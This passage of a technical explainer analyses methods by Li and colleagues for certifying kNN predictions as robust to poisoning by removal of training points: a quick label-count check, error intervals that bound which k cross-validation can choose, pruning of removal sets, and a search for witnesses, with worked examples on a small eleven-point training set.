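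The drawing is enough to show that the prediction for this input isn't robust, whichever k cross-validation chooses. If cross-validation on T chooses k = 1, the prediction is "star". Removing that star makes it "triangle" at either candidate k, because the two nearest remaining points are both triangles. If cross-validation chooses k = 3, the prediction is "triangle". Removing two triangles makes it "star" at k = 3 and also at k = 1, where the nearest point is still the star. Li and colleagues present the input as one whose status the quick check leaves unknown. The check can't detect that the prediction isn't robust, because it can only prove robustness.

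### Label counts in place of removal sets

The check is fast because it works with label counts and never lists removal sets. Li and colleagues call the label counts of a removal set its removal strategy. For three neighbours, two with label a and one with label b, there are six ways to remove one or two points:

| Removal strategy | Removal sets that it stands for |
|---|---|
| one a | the first a; the second a |
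| one b | the b |
| two a's | both a's |
| one a and one b | the first a with the b; the second a with the b |

The six removal sets form the concrete domain, and the four strategies form the abstract domain. These terms come from abstract interpretation, a method Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about programs without running them on every input. The method replaces a large set of exact states with a smaller set of summaries, each covering many states. If a property holds for every state a summary covers, the analysis has to examine only the summary.

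Grouping removal sets by their label counts still leaves too many cases to check, about 10¹⁶ with ten classes and n = 180. At each candidate k, the check needs only one of them, the removal of n points with label y, because no other removal harms y more.

The check needs very little computation. A program measures the distance from x to each training point once and ranks the nearest K + n points, where K is the largest candidate k. It then goes down the ranking, keeping a running count of each label, and records the counts at positions k and k + n for each candidate k. Li and colleagues report that the check often takes less than a second, even on their large datasets.

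The summaries discard the positions of the removed points. The test is still exact at fixed k, because if the attacker removes n stars from the k + n nearest points, the vote is the same whichever n stars they are. But the choice of stars can make a large difference to cross-validation, where each star is both a point to classify and a voter for the points around it.

### Robust predictions that the check misses

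The quick check returns True exactly when V(T′, k, x) is the same for every T′ in Δₙ(T) and every candidate k, whereas robustness requires this only at k = κ(T′). The check is therefore sound and complete against a stronger attacker who removes up to n points and also chooses any candidate k. In the actual problem, the removed points determine k, so the check can return False because of pairs (T′, k) that never occur.

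Cross-validation may be unable to choose some candidates, whichever n points are removed. The eleven points from the previous section are stars at 1, 100, 101, 103 and 106.5 and triangles at −4.5, −2, 3.5, 104.8, 200 and 201. Suppose the candidates are k = 1, 3 and 9, the input is at 100.4, and n = 1. The two nearest points are stars, and so are three of the four nearest, so the label "star" passes at k = 1 and k = 3. At k = 9, the ten nearest points are five stars and five triangles. Removing a star leaves the triangles ahead five to four, so the check returns False.

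Cross-validation never chooses k = 9 here. On the full set of eleven points, leave-one-out misclassifies all eleven at k = 9. After the removal of a star, it makes four errors at k = 9 and at most two at k = 3. After the removal of a triangle, it misclassifies all ten remaining points at k = 9 and at most four at k = 3. The prediction is robust, and the check fails to certify it only because it includes k = 9, which cross-validation does not choose after any removal. Such candidates are common in practice, since a list that runs to a tenth of |T| usually includes many values far too large to classify well. The 2022 method of Li and colleagues removes them by bounding the cross-validation errors.

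To certify the input at 104.7, a verifier has to do more than shorten the list of candidate k. It has to follow the same removal set through both the choice of k and the vote. When ties between candidates go to the larger k, the input's label "star" is robust at n = 1. The check still returns False at k = 1, because the nearest point is the triangle at 104.8 and the next is a star. A single removal can make cross-validation choose k = 1, but only if it removes that triangle, which leaves a star as the nearest point.

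## Bounding the values of k that cross-validation can choose

The quick check fails for some robust inputs because it tests values of k that cross-validation could never choose. The 2022 FMCAD method of Li and colleagues bounds the cross-validation error that each candidate k could have after at most n removals, discards the candidates that always do worse than some other candidate, and runs the vote test only on the rest. If every remaining k passes with the same label, the prediction is n-poisoning robust. Otherwise the method returns "unknown".

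Li and colleagues' FMCAD slides outline this method and show how removals change the vote on a single training point. Their companion paper on mislabelled training data gives pseudocode for the same kind of analysis, but for relabelled rather than removed points. Putting the slides' removal rules into that pseudocode gives a complete procedure for removals, though the 2022 program may differ in detail.

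### From error intervals to a set of possible k

For each candidate k, let LB_k and UB_k be a lower and an upper bound on its cross-validation error, valid for every possible clean set T′ in Δₙ(T). Let minUB be the smallest of all the upper bounds. The set of possible k, which Li and colleagues call KSet, is

KSet = { k : LB_k ≤ minUB }.

In an example from the companion paper, Li and colleagues consider four candidates with error intervals [0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.3], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.5]. The smallest upper bound is 0.2, so KSet contains only the first two candidates. The other two are excluded because their error is at least 0.3 on every clean set, while the first candidate's error is at most 0.2.

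KSet contains every value of k that cross-validation can choose. Let s be the candidate whose upper bound is minUB. On any T′, the error of s is at most minUB and the error of any candidate outside KSet is greater than minUB, so cross-validation never chooses a candidate outside KSet. Because the second inequality is strict, this holds however ties between candidates are broken.

KSet always contains the k that cross-validation chooses from T, because T itself belongs to Δₙ(T). If every k in KSet passes the vote test with the same label, that label is therefore the current prediction. KSet may also contain values that cross-validation never chooses, which can prevent certification but can't make a certificate wrong.

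### Bounds for one validation point

A validation point is a training point whose label cross-validation predicts from the other groups. Let v be a validation point in group G with label y. Let N be the k + n points outside G that are nearest to v, and let c(l) be the number of points in N with label l. After any n removals, the k points that vote on v all belong to N, as with the vote on an input.

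The upper bound counts the validation points that could be wrong. The removal that does v the most harm takes away n points with label y. The point v can be wrong if

c(y) − n ≤ c(l) for some other label l.

This is the condition under which the vote test fails, with v in place of the input and y as the label to defend. The condition also holds for any point that kNN already misclassifies, because a label passes the vote test only if it wins the current vote.

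For the lower bound, the program counts the validation points that are wrong whatever the attacker inserted. Here the removals should help y, so they take away other labels and leave every point with label y in place. A label l stops beating y once it has fewer votes than y, which requires the removal of

max(0, c(l) − c(y) + 1)

points with label l. If these numbers, added up over all the other labels, come to more than n, then no removal set makes v correct.

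The sum is necessary because the rivals share the n removals. Suppose k = 8 and n = 2, the validation point is a star, and the ten points in N are three stars, four triangles and three squares. Bringing the triangles below the stars takes two removals, and bringing the squares below the stars takes one more. The total of three exceeds n, so the point always counts as an error.

If the classifier's tie rule favours y over l, one fewer removal is enough for l, and in this example the star could win. A verifier that doesn't know how the classifier breaks ties should widen the interval by counting a tie as an error in the upper bound and as a correct answer in the lower bound.

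The slides illustrate these two rules with k = 3 and n = 2, where only the five nearest neighbours matter. Suppose the correct label is "star" and the five neighbours, nearest first, are square, square, star, star, star. The current vote is two squares to one star, which is wrong, but removing both squares leaves three stars. If the order is star, star, square, square, star, the current vote is right, and removing two stars makes it wrong.

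### When the validation points are themselves removed

The points that are always wrong are wrong for as long as they remain in the training set. Any of them may be poisoned, though, and removing a point also removes its error. The lower bound therefore has to allow for losing up to n errors from the total.

Without this allowance, the method would be unsound. Suppose n = 2, ten validation points are always wrong at k = 9, and at most nine points can ever be wrong at k = 1. Comparing ten with nine would exclude k = 9. But if the removal set contains two of the ten, k = 9 may make only eight errors while k = 1 still makes nine. Cross-validation would then choose k = 9, where the method had not tested the vote.

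Removals also shrink the groups, so an error can make up a larger share of its group than before. Let p be the number of groups, let group j have g_j points, and let M_j of them be always wrong and U_j possibly wrong at candidate k. If r points leave the group, its error rate lies between (M_j − r)/(g_j − r), or zero if that is negative, and U_j/(g_j − r). Let g be the size of the smallest group, with n less than g. The loss of r points then moves either end by at most r/(g − n), and the values of r add up to at most n over all the groups. Averaging over the groups gives

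LB_k = (1/p) Σ M_j/g_j − n/(p(g − n)),

UB_k = (1/p) Σ U_j/g_j + n/(p(g − n)).

For MNIST, with ten groups of 6,000 and n = 180, the extra term is only about 0.31 percentage points because the groups share the n removals. A cruder calculation that let every group lose 180 points would widen the interval by about 3.1 percentage points at each end, which could easily exceed the difference between two candidates.

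The companion pseudocode does not allow for this. Relabelling leaves the group sizes unchanged, but correcting a validation point's own label may still turn an error into a correct prediction.

The calculation is simpler in leave-one-out cross-validation, where a program can compare error counts. The lower bound on the error count is the number of points that are always misclassified, minus n, and the upper bound is the number that could be misclassified.

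### The eleven-point example

With n = 1 and leave-one-out cross-validation on the eleven-point training set, the outcome for each validation point depends on its two nearest neighbours at k = 1 and its four nearest at k = 3. The table lists these neighbours in order of distance, with ★ for a star and ▲ for a triangle.

| Validation point | Two nearest | At k = 1 | Four nearest | At k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
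| Star at 1 | ▲▲ | always wrong | ▲▲▲★ | always wrong |
| Star at 100 or at 101 | ★★ | always right | ★★▲★ | always right |
| Star at 103 or at 106.5 | ▲★ | either | ▲★★★ | always right |
| Triangle at 104.8 | ★★ | always wrong | ★★★★ | always wrong |
| Triangle at −4.5 or at −2 | ▲★ | either | ▲★▲★ | either |
| Triangle at 3.5 | ★▲ | either | ★▲▲★ | either |
| Triangle at 200 or at 201 | ▲★ | either | ▲★▲★ | either |

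At k = 1, two points are always wrong and seven could be right or wrong, so the number of errors appears to lie between 2 and 9. At k = 3, two are always wrong and five could be right or wrong, which gives a range from 2 to 7.

| Candidate | Range without the allowance | Range with the allowance | True range over all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 6 |
| k = 3 | 2 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

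The true minimum at k = 3 is below the uncorrected lower bound. It occurs when only the star at 1 is removed. kNN misclassifies this star at k = 3 whenever it is present, so removing it leaves the triangle at 104.8 as the only error. The allowance lowers the bound to 1, which covers this case.

The smallest upper bound is 7 and both lower bounds are 1, so KSet contains both candidates. This is correct, because cross-validation chooses k = 3 on the full set and k = 1 when the triangle at 104.8 is removed. With both candidates in KSet, the interval method tests the same votes as the quick check and certifies the same inputs. For example, it leaves the input at 104.7 undecided, even though that input is robust when ties between candidates go to the larger k.

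### Why the intervals are too wide

The upper ends are far above the true maxima because the calculation chooses the worst removal set separately for each validation point, while a real rerun uses the same removal set for all of them.

At k = 3, the triangle at −4.5 is misclassified if the attacker's point was the triangle at −2 or the one at 3.5. The triangle at 200 is misclassified if the attacker's point was the triangle at 201 or the one at 104.8. No single removal causes both errors. The most harmful removals take one of the three triangles near zero and cause the other two to be misclassified, which makes four errors with the two permanent ones. The bound of 7 would require all five changeable triangles to be misclassified at once.

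At k = 1, each removal can make the prediction wrong for only one more point. Removing the triangle at −2 makes the prediction at −4.5 wrong, and removing the one at 201 makes the prediction at 200 wrong. The true maximum is therefore 5 + 1 = 6, but the bound adds all four such changes and reaches 9.

The effect grows with n, especially at small k. At k = 1, a validation point could be misclassified if any of its n + 1 nearest neighbours has a different label, and it is certain to be misclassified only if all of them do. As n increases, the interval soon stretches from almost no errors to errors on nearly every validation point. Small values of k therefore tend to stay in KSet, and the vote test is also hardest to pass at these values.

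Better bounds for each candidate wouldn't remove all the imprecision. In the earlier example, k = 9 is added to the candidates and the quick check can't certify a robust input at 100.4. At k = 9 the five stars are always wrong and the six triangles could be right or wrong, so the error range is 4 to 11 after the allowance, which is also the true range. The error at k = 3 is at most 7, so k = 9 stays in KSet, the vote test fails there, and the input remains undecided.

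Replacing the intervals with the true ranges would give the same outcome, because the maximum number of errors at k = 3 and the minimum at k = 9 are both 4. But k = 3 makes four errors only after a triangle is removed, and k = 9 makes four only after a star is removed. Comparing one candidate's worst case with another's best case therefore combines removals that can't both have happened.

A verifier could instead bound the difference between two candidates under the same removal. The stars at 100, 101, 103 and 106.5 are always right at k = 3 and always wrong at k = 9. Only the triangle at 104.8 can be wrong at k = 3 while it is right at k = 9. So k = 9 makes at least three more errors than k = 3, or at least two more if one of those four stars is removed. Cross-validation therefore never chooses k = 9, and the input at 100.4 passes the vote test at both remaining candidates. However, the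 verifier has to compare pairs of candidates, and 6,000 candidates form about 18 million pairs.

### Comparison with the quick check

The interval method certifies every input that the quick check certifies, because if the vote passes with the same label at every candidate k, it also passes at those in KSet. It also certifies inputs for which the quick check fails only at candidates outside KSet.

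Suppose T has stars at each integer from 1 to 10 and triangles at 101, 102, 103 and 104. The candidates are 1 and 9, n = 1, and cross-validation is leave-one-out. For an input at 102.6, the label at k = 1 is "triangle" because the two nearest points are both triangles. At k = 9 it is "star" because T has only four triangles. The quick check returns False because the two labels differ.

At k = 1 no validation point can be misclassified, because each has at least two points of its own class nearer than any point of the other class. At k = 9 all four triangles are always misclassified, since each has only three other triangles to vote for its class, and the stars are always classified correctly. The error intervals are 0 to 0 for k = 1 and 3 to 4 for k = 9, so KSet contains only k = 1. The vote test at k = 1 certifies the prediction.

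This precision takes much more computation, because the interval method has to rank the neighbours of every point in T, not just those of one input, and then run its two tests at every candidate. On MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 6,000 candidates, that makes 360 million combinations of a validation point and a candidate. Ordinary cross-validation makes just as many predictions, and the interval method only looks at n more neighbours for each, so its running time should be of the same order as the 30 minutes that Li and colleagues estimate for choosing k on MNIST. The quick check often takes less than a second.

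KSet depends on T, n, the groups and the list of candidates, but not on the input, so a user can compute it once and reuse it. If it takes 30 minutes on MNIST, that adds about a fifth of a second for each of the 10,000 test images. The vote test that follows is no slower than the quick check, because it covers the same candidates or fewer. For one input, it makes sense to run the quick check first and compute KSet only if that fails. For thousands of inputs, computing the intervals adds little time per input.

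An interval certificate, unlike a quick-check certificate, holds only for the groups on which the program computed the bounds. If a user reshuffles the data before each run, cross-validation might choose a k outside KSet, for which the program hasn't tested the vote.

Li and colleagues' 2023 program runs the quick check but skips the error intervals. Inputs that fail the check go directly to a search through removal sets. The search runs cross-validation on actual training sets, so it doesn't combine removals that can't occur together.

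## Pruning the subsets that could be the poison

When the quick check returns False, Li and colleagues' 2023 program runs cross-validation once on T to get the default label y. It then checks whether any removal set changes that label. Most removal sets take away too few points near the input to affect the vote at any candidate k. The subroutine GenPromisingSubsets calculates the minimum number of nearby points a removal set must include to change the vote, and discards the sets with fewer.

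### The minimal violating removal

For a candidate k, removing i of the k + i points nearest the input leaves k points to vote. The minimal violating removal, m_k, is the smallest i for which some choice of those i points makes a label other than y win. If removing up to n points can't do this, the program sets m_k to n + 1, and y still wins at that k.

Removing i points with label y does the most harm, as in the vote test for a single k. So m_k is the smallest i at which y no longer leads every other label by more than i among the k + i nearest points, with ties handled as in that test. In the earlier example with ten neighbours and k = 5, "star" passed the test for every n up to 4 and failed at n = 5, so m_5 = 5. For k = 1, m_1 is the number of points that rank ahead of the first one with a label other than y.

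The label y is the same for every candidate k, because it is the prediction that the program must confirm or overturn. The quick check instead tests the label that wins at each k. If another label already wins at some candidate k, m_k is 0.

### The monotonicity theorem

The program could find m_k by testing i = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the label changes, but Li and colleagues use a faster search. It relies on a theorem that if removing i of the k + i nearest points can produce a label other than y, then removing j of the k + j nearest points can too, for any j larger than i.

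If j removals can't change the label from y, no smaller number can. Suppose that removing a set S of i < j points from the k + i nearest leaves k voters with a winner other than y. Removing S together with all the points ranked from k + i + 1 to k + j takes j points from the k + j nearest and leaves the same k voters, so j removals can change the label too.

The theorem also follows from counting. Increasing i by one adds one point to the neighbourhood, so the lead of y over any other label grows by at most one. The lead that y needs grows by one, so the difference between the two never increases. In the ten-neighbour example, the lead of "star" minus i is 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and −1 as i goes from 0 to 5.

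Because the answers change from "no" to "yes" only once, the program can find m_k by binary search. It starts with the possible values of m_k, from 0 to n + 1, and tests the middle one. If that many removals can change the label, m_k is no larger than the middle value, and otherwise it is larger. Each test rules out about half of the remaining values. For n = 180, the setting for MNIST, there are 182 possible values, so 8 tests are enough, while testing the numbers from 1 to 180 in order would take up to 180.

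Li and colleagues describe this as a speedup of more than 20 times, which is correct for this step but makes little difference to the total running time, because the cross-validations that follow take far longer. With 6,000 candidates, the tests on one MNIST input fall from about a million to 48,000. Each test only compares ten label counts, so a program that records the label counts at every rank could run the million tests quickly too.

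### An example that depends on a tie

Li and colleagues illustrate the search with an input whose default label is "star", chosen at k = 1. They compute the minimal violating removal for the candidate k = 2, with a poisoning threshold of n = 5. The three nearest points are two stars and a triangle, the four nearest are two of each, and the five nearest are three stars and two triangles. The possible answers run from 0 to 6.

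| Number tested | Nearest points | After removing that many stars | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 stars, 2 triangles | 2 triangles | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 2 stars, 1 triangle | 1 star, 1 triangle | 0 to 1 |
| 0 | 2 stars | 2 stars | 1 |

The search returns 1 because the tied vote in the second row goes to "triangle". If ties go to "star", one removal isn't enough, so the search tries two. Removing two stars from the four nearest points leaves two triangles, so the answer is 2. The answer is also 2 if ties go to the label of the closest voter, because removing either of the two nearest stars leaves the other one closer than the triangle.

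If the program returns 1 when the true value is 2, it merely keeps some removal sets that can't change the label. If it returns 2 when the true value is 1, it may discard the only one that changes it, so counting a doubtful tie as a change is the safe choice here too.

### The reduced search space

For each candidate k with m_k ≤ n, GenPromisingSubsets splits T into the k + n points nearest the input and all the rest. It then lists every removal set R made of two parts:

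- R₁, which contains at least m_k of the k + n nearest points;
- R₂, which contains at most n − |R₁| of the other points and may be empty.

Li and colleagues write the reduced search space as ∇ₙˣ(T). It contains the training set T \ R for every such R at every candidate. R₂ can come from anywhere in T because a distant point can still affect which k cross-validation chooses.

The pruning never discards a violating removal set. Suppose removing R changes the prediction, and let k be the value that cross-validation chooses after the removal. Let i be the number of points in R that are among the k + n nearest to the input. As in the vote test, the k voters are the k + i nearest points minus exactly i of them, and their winning label isn't y. By the definition of m_k, i is at least m_k. So R has enough nearby points to be in the list for this k, and it has at most n − i other points.

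Removing a set outside the list therefore cannot change the label at any candidate k, so the program can skip that set without running cross-validation. If the program reruns the classifier with each listed set removed in turn and the label never changes, the prediction is n-poisoning robust.

For an input at 3 in the eleven-point example, pruning leaves 2 removal sets instead of 11. The candidates are k = 1 and k = 3, n = 1, and the default label is "triangle". At k = 3, the four nearest points are three triangles and a star, so one removal can't change the vote and k = 3 drops out. At k = 1, the two nearest points are the triangle at 3.5 and the star at 1, so m_1 = 1. One of the 2 remaining sets removes the triangle at 3.5, and this set is the witness when ties between candidates go to the smaller k.

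The subroutine counts the points in R₁ and ignores their labels. With only two labels, it could be stricter and require at least m_k points with label y, since removing a point with the other label never reduces the number of votes for y. This would be unsafe with three or more labels, which all the datasets of Li and colleagues have. Suppose that k = 3, that the nearest points in order are star, square, triangle and triangle, and that "star" wins the three-way tie. Removing the square brings in the second triangle, so "triangle" wins by two votes to one even though no star was removed.

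### How many sets remain

For one candidate k with m_k ≤ n, the number of removal sets in the list is

Σ C(k + n, a) · [C(|T| − k − n, 0) + … + C(|T| − k − n, n − a)],

where the sum runs over a, the size of R₁, from m_k to n. Iris has 135 training points. With n = 3 and k = 5, the neighbourhood has 8 points and the rest of the training set has 127. If m_5 = 2, there are 28 ways to choose two neighbours, each either alone or with one of the 127 distant points, and 56 ways to choose three neighbours. That makes 28 × 128 + 56 = 3,640 sets, or less than 1% of the 410,175 possible removal sets.

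| Minimal violating removal at k = 5 | Removal sets to test | Share of all 410,175 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410,175 | 100% |
| 1 | 68,672 | 17% |
| 2 | 3,640 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 56 | 0.01% |
| 4 (no violation possible) | 0 | 0% |

Most of the reduction in subsets comes from choosing fewer distant points. Each neighbour that a removal set must contain takes up one of the n places, leaving one fewer to fill from the many other points in T.

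These counts are for a single candidate, but the program needs the sets for all of them. On Iris the candidates run from 1 to 13. If m_5 = 2 but m_1 = 1, the list for k = 1 alone has 35,384 sets, so the candidate with the smallest m_k largely determines the number of sets to search. Many sets appear in the lists of several candidates, and the program should test each only once.

When n is in the hundreds, far too many sets still remain to check. On MNIST with n = 180, the number of possible removal sets has 531 digits. Suppose the only candidate left is k = 10 and its minimal violating removal is 90, so half of the supposed poison must lie among the 190 nearest images. This requirement reduces the number of sets by a factor of more than 10¹⁸⁰, but the remaining number still has 348 digits.

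Even when the minimum is as large as possible, m_k = n, too many sets remain to test unless k is very small. All the removed points must then come from the k + n nearest, which gives C(k + n, n) sets. That is 181 sets at k = 1, about a million at k = 3, and about 1.6 × 10²⁷ at k = 20. A program that tested a million sets per second would need about fifty trillion years at k = 20.

Li and colleagues report that the reduced space is often significantly smaller than the original, which is consistent with these figures. But a smaller space helps to certify a prediction only if the program can search all of it. At large n it rarely can, so an input that fails the quick check will almost always end as falsified or unknown. The reduced space is still useful for finding witnesses, because it leaves out sets that can't be witnesses.

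The program also can't store a space of this size. In the pseudocode, GenPromisingSubsets returns the whole collection before the search begins, and the time limit applies only to the search. An implementation has to produce the removal sets one at a time, or it would never reach the first rerun on MNIST. The loop over R₁ has no upper limit on size. The result is still correct, because no R₂ fits when R₁ has more than n points, but stopping at n would avoid listing useless sets.

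### When the minimum is zero

If m_k = 0 for even one candidate k, the pruning removes nothing, however large the minimum is at the other candidates. R₁ may then be empty, so every removal set of at most n points qualifies and the reduced space equals Δₙ(T). The minimum m_k is 0 exactly when the k nearest points of T, with nothing removed, already give a label other than y.

The input at 0 in the eleven-point example is such a case. The default label is "triangle", but the nearest point is the star at 1, so m_1 = 0 and all 11 single removals stay in the search space. They have to stay, because the witness is the triangle at 104.8. The vote at k = 1 already differs from the default, so an attacker only has to make cross-validation choose k = 1. The points whose removal does this may be anywhere, so an argument about the input's neighbours cannot rule them out.

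On this input, a program that began its binary search at 1 instead of 0 would find that one removal is enough at k = 1 and would require that removal to be one of the two nearest points, the star at 1 or the triangle at −2. Removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so the program would wrongly certify the prediction as robust. The pseudocode and worked example of Li and colleagues both start at 0.

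Li and colleagues call the zero case rare and report that it never occurred in their experiments. This is hard to reconcile with their candidates for k, which run from 1 to a tenth of |T|. The zero case is avoided only if the default label of every input that reaches this step wins at every whole number in that range. This is plausible on Iris, which has only 15 test inputs and 13 candidates. On Letter, k goes up to 1,899, while each of the 26 letters has about 730 training examples if they are equally common. At k = 1,899, more than 1,100 votes would then go to letters other than the winner. The winning letter would have to match the label of the single nearest point for all 1,000 test inputs, apart from any that the program never got to.

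Small values of k also cause problems. When the two nearest points have different labels, the vote at k = 2 is tied. If the tie goes to the second point's label, k = 1 and k = 2 give different predictions, so at least one of them has a minimum of 0 whichever label is the default.

The MNIST results also suggest that some of the undecided inputs were zero cases. At n = 1, the quick check certified 90% of the inputs and the program left the other 10% undecided. If none of these was a zero case, the default label won at all 6,000 candidates for each of them, yet led by at most one vote somewhere among the 6,001 nearest images. Some inputs will fit that description, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

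The claim also conflicts with the reason for analysing cross-validation. When removals change a prediction only by changing k, another label must already win on the full training set at the new k, so every such case is a zero case. If the zero case never occurred, no test input in the experiments could have changed its label through k alone, and cross-validation could have mattered only in combination with removals near the input. Li and colleagues' drawing of a failure of the quick check also shows a zero case, since the label is "star" at k = 1 and "triangle" at k = 3.

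Li and colleagues don't explain how they counted, so the discrepancy may come from the implementation or from a narrower meaning of the claim. When the list of candidates is long, users of the method can expect the zero case to be common, with no pruning for those inputs.

The error intervals of the 2022 method could remove some of these cases. GenPromisingSubsets could loop over only KSet, the candidates that those intervals can't rule out. This would miss no violating set, because the k chosen after any removal is always in KSet. For the earlier input at 102.6, with n = 1 and the candidates 1 and 9, the default label is "triangle" but the label at k = 9 is "star". The minimum at k = 9 is therefore 0, and all 14 single removals need a rerun when the loop covers both candidates. KSet contains only k = 1, where one removal can't change the vote, so looping over KSet leaves no removal set to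 check and the program can certify the input at once.

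## Searching for a concrete poisoning set

Pruning leaves a list of removal sets that might change the label. Checking a set requires rerunning the classifier without those points. Li and colleagues' 2023 program does this with a shortened cross-validation that reuses the results for T, and it stops at the first set that changes the label.

### The whole procedure

For an input x and a threshold n, the program works as follows:

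1. Run the quick check. If it returns True, return "certified".
2. Run one full cross-validation on T, store its results, and take the vote at the chosen k. This gives the default label y.
3. Use the minimal violating removals to build the reduced list of removal sets.
4. Take a removal set R from the list. Update the stored cross-validation results to find the k chosen from T \ R, and take the vote of x among the k nearest points of T \ R.
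5. If the label differs from y, return "falsified" with R as the witness. Otherwise go back to step 4.
6. If the list runs out, return "certified". If the time limit expires with sets still on the list, return "unknown".

The quick check needs no cross-validation, but pruning has to wait for it because it needs to know y.

| Where the program stops | Verdict | What supports the verdict |
|---|---|---|
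| The quick check passes | certified | label counts near the input |
| A rerun gives another label | falsified | the witness |
| The list runs out | certified | the pruning and every rerun |
| The time limit expires | unknown | nothing |

For the input at 0 in the eleven-point example, with n = 1 and ties between candidates going to the larger k, the quick check returns False at k = 1 because the two nearest points are a star and a triangle. The default label is "triangle", and pruning keeps all 11 single removals. If the program goes through the points from left to right, the first seven removals leave the label unchanged. The eighth, which removes the triangle at 104.8, changes the label to "star", and the program returns "falsified".

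### Why the proof and the search stay separate

The quick check is an over-approximation, so a prediction that passes is robust, but one that fails may be robust too. The search is an under-approximation until it finishes. Every training set it tests is a possible clean set, so a changed label is a real violation, but unchanged labels don't prove robustness while untested sets remain.

Li and colleagues use the two methods one after the other and stress that they never mix them. For the input at 100.4, with candidates 1, 3 and 9, the vote fails at k = 9, but cross-validation never chooses that value. A tool that reported this failure as a falsification would reject a robust prediction. A tool that tested a thousand removal sets and then reported "certified" could accept a prediction that is not robust.

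The search uses two over-approximations, but neither can change a verdict. Pruning discards only sets that can't change the label, and the rerun tests every set that remains. The shortened cross-validation also uses the quick check, but only to skip training points whose classification can't change.

### Updating the errors instead of recomputing them

Cross-validation on T \ R repeats most of the work already done for T, because removing a small set R leaves the neighbours of most validation points unchanged.

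The full cross-validation in step 2 therefore stores the assignment of points to groups and the set of misclassified points for each group at each candidate k. On MNIST, storing these sets takes about 45 megabytes, with one bit for each image at each of the 6,000 candidates.

For a removal set R, the program deletes R from the groups and corrects each stored error set E. There are three kinds of correction:

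- A misclassified point is in R. It is no longer a validation point, so the program deletes it from E.
- A misclassified point is still in the training set but is now classified correctly, because removing R changed its neighbours. The program deletes this point too.
- A correctly classified point is still in the training set but is now misclassified. The program adds it to E.

If F is the set of points that become right and W the set of points that become wrong, the new error set is

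E′ = (E \ (R ∪ F)) ∪ W.

The program divides the size of E′ by the group's new size, averages over the groups, and chooses the k with the lowest average. This gives the same result as a full cross-validation on the inherited groups.

To find F and W, the program reclassifies only the points in what Li and colleagues call the influenced set. A point v in group G belongs to this set if it meets three conditions:

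- v is not in R;
- at least one point of R is among the K nearest neighbours of v outside G, where K is the largest candidate k;
- the quick check returns False for v, with T \ G as the training set.

Every other point v keeps its old result. Either R contains none of the K nearest neighbours of v, so v has the same voters as before at every candidate k, or the quick check returns True for v, so no removal of up to n points changes its predicted label at any candidate k.

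Li and colleagues describe the last condition as selecting points that may be misclassified after a removal. The check also identifies points that are always misclassified, which can stay in the error sets without a retest. The result for a training point v doesn't depend on R, so a program can compute it once and reuse it throughout the search.

### Which points need retesting when 104.8 is removed

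The largest candidate for k in the eleven-point example is 3, so the second condition concerns each point's three nearest neighbours. The table covers the removal of the triangle at 104.8 with n = 1.

| Validation point | Is 104.8 among its three nearest? | Does the quick check settle it? | Retest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star at 1 | no | yes, always wrong | no |
| Triangles at −4.5, −2 and 3.5 | no | no | no |
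| Stars at 100 and 101 | yes | yes, always right | no |
| Stars at 103 and 106.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Triangles at 200 and 201 | yes | no | yes |

On the full set, the misclassified points at k = 1 are the stars at 1, 103 and 106.5 and the triangles at 3.5 and 104.8. At k = 3 they are the star at 1 and the triangle at 104.8. The program first deletes the triangle at 104.8 from both sets and then retests four points.

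At k = 1, the stars at 103 and 106.5 are now classified correctly, because each has a star as its nearest neighbour. The triangles at 200 and 201 are still correct, which leaves two errors, the star at 1 and the triangle at 3.5. At k = 3, the two stars are still correct, but the triangles at 200 and 201 become wrong, since each has one triangle and two stars among its three nearest points. The star at 1 is also wrong, so k = 3 gives three errors and cross-validation chooses k = 1.

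The update makes eight predictions, for four points at two candidate values of k, while a fresh leave-one-out run on the ten remaining points makes 20. Over all 11 single removals, the updates make 42 predictions and fresh runs make 220.

### How much the update saves

The saving depends on the largest candidate k. If it is |T|/10, each validation point has |T|/10 neighbours in its largest neighbourhood, so each training point belongs to |T|/10 of these neighbourhoods on average. Removing one point can therefore influence about a tenth of the training set before the quick check settles any of it.

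If the removed points are scattered at random, a share of roughly 0.9^|R| of the validation points have no removed point in their largest neighbourhood. One removal influences about 10% of the points, three influence 27%, and 16 influence 81%. With 180 removals, the expected number of unaffected images in all of MNIST is far below one. Removed points that lie close together influence fewer validation points because their neighbourhoods overlap.

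At large n, almost all of the saving therefore comes from the quick check, which also settles fewer test inputs as n grows. On Letter with n = 190, Li and colleagues' program certified only 5.6% of the test inputs. If the training points are similar, an update in that setting has to reclassify nearly all of them.

Two changes would reduce retesting and keep the test sound. The quick check for v could use |R| in place of n, since the number of removed points is known during the search. The program could also store each point's ranked neighbours. If the nearest removed point is the 400th neighbour of v, the votes at k = 1 to 399 can't change, so only candidates of 400 or more need a retest. Li and colleagues' pseudocode retests every influenced point at every candidate.

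### Checking a witness

Anyone can check a "falsified" verdict without trusting the program that produced it. The checker confirms that the witness has at most n points, all from T, then runs ordinary kNN with cross-validation twice, once on T and once on T without the witness, and compares the predicted labels. Both runs must use the same groups, candidate list and tie rules as the program. On MNIST this takes about an hour, if one cross-validation takes 30 minutes. The check uses no pruning or stored error sets, so a bug in either can't make a false witness pass.

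Some methods propose removal sets without rerunning the classifier on them. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes two algorithms that estimate how much removing a training point would change a prediction, and collect points until the estimated change is large enough to flip it. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, tested both algorithms by deleting the proposed points and retraining. On a language task with three labels, the algorithms proposed a set for about 90% of inputs, but deleting it almost never changed the prediction. Su and colleagues suspect that the formulation doesn't suit tasks with more than two labels because it was designed for two.

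A "certified" verdict has no witness to rerun. A short independent program can check a quick certificate by recounting the labels around the input at every candidate k. A certificate from an exhausted search depends on correct minimal violating removals, correct updates, and a loop that reached every set, and the only full check is to repeat the search. For example, a program that started the binary search at 1 instead of 0 would wrongly certify the input at 0, but every witness it reported would pass a rerun.

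The search returns the first witness it finds, which may contain many irrelevant points. Su and colleagues shrink their removal sets by searching within them for smaller sets that still change the prediction. The same method works here if cross-validation is rerun for each smaller set. It may miss the smallest witness, because one removal can undo the effect of another, so a witness can contain a smaller one even when the sets in between leave the label unchanged.

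### The order of the search

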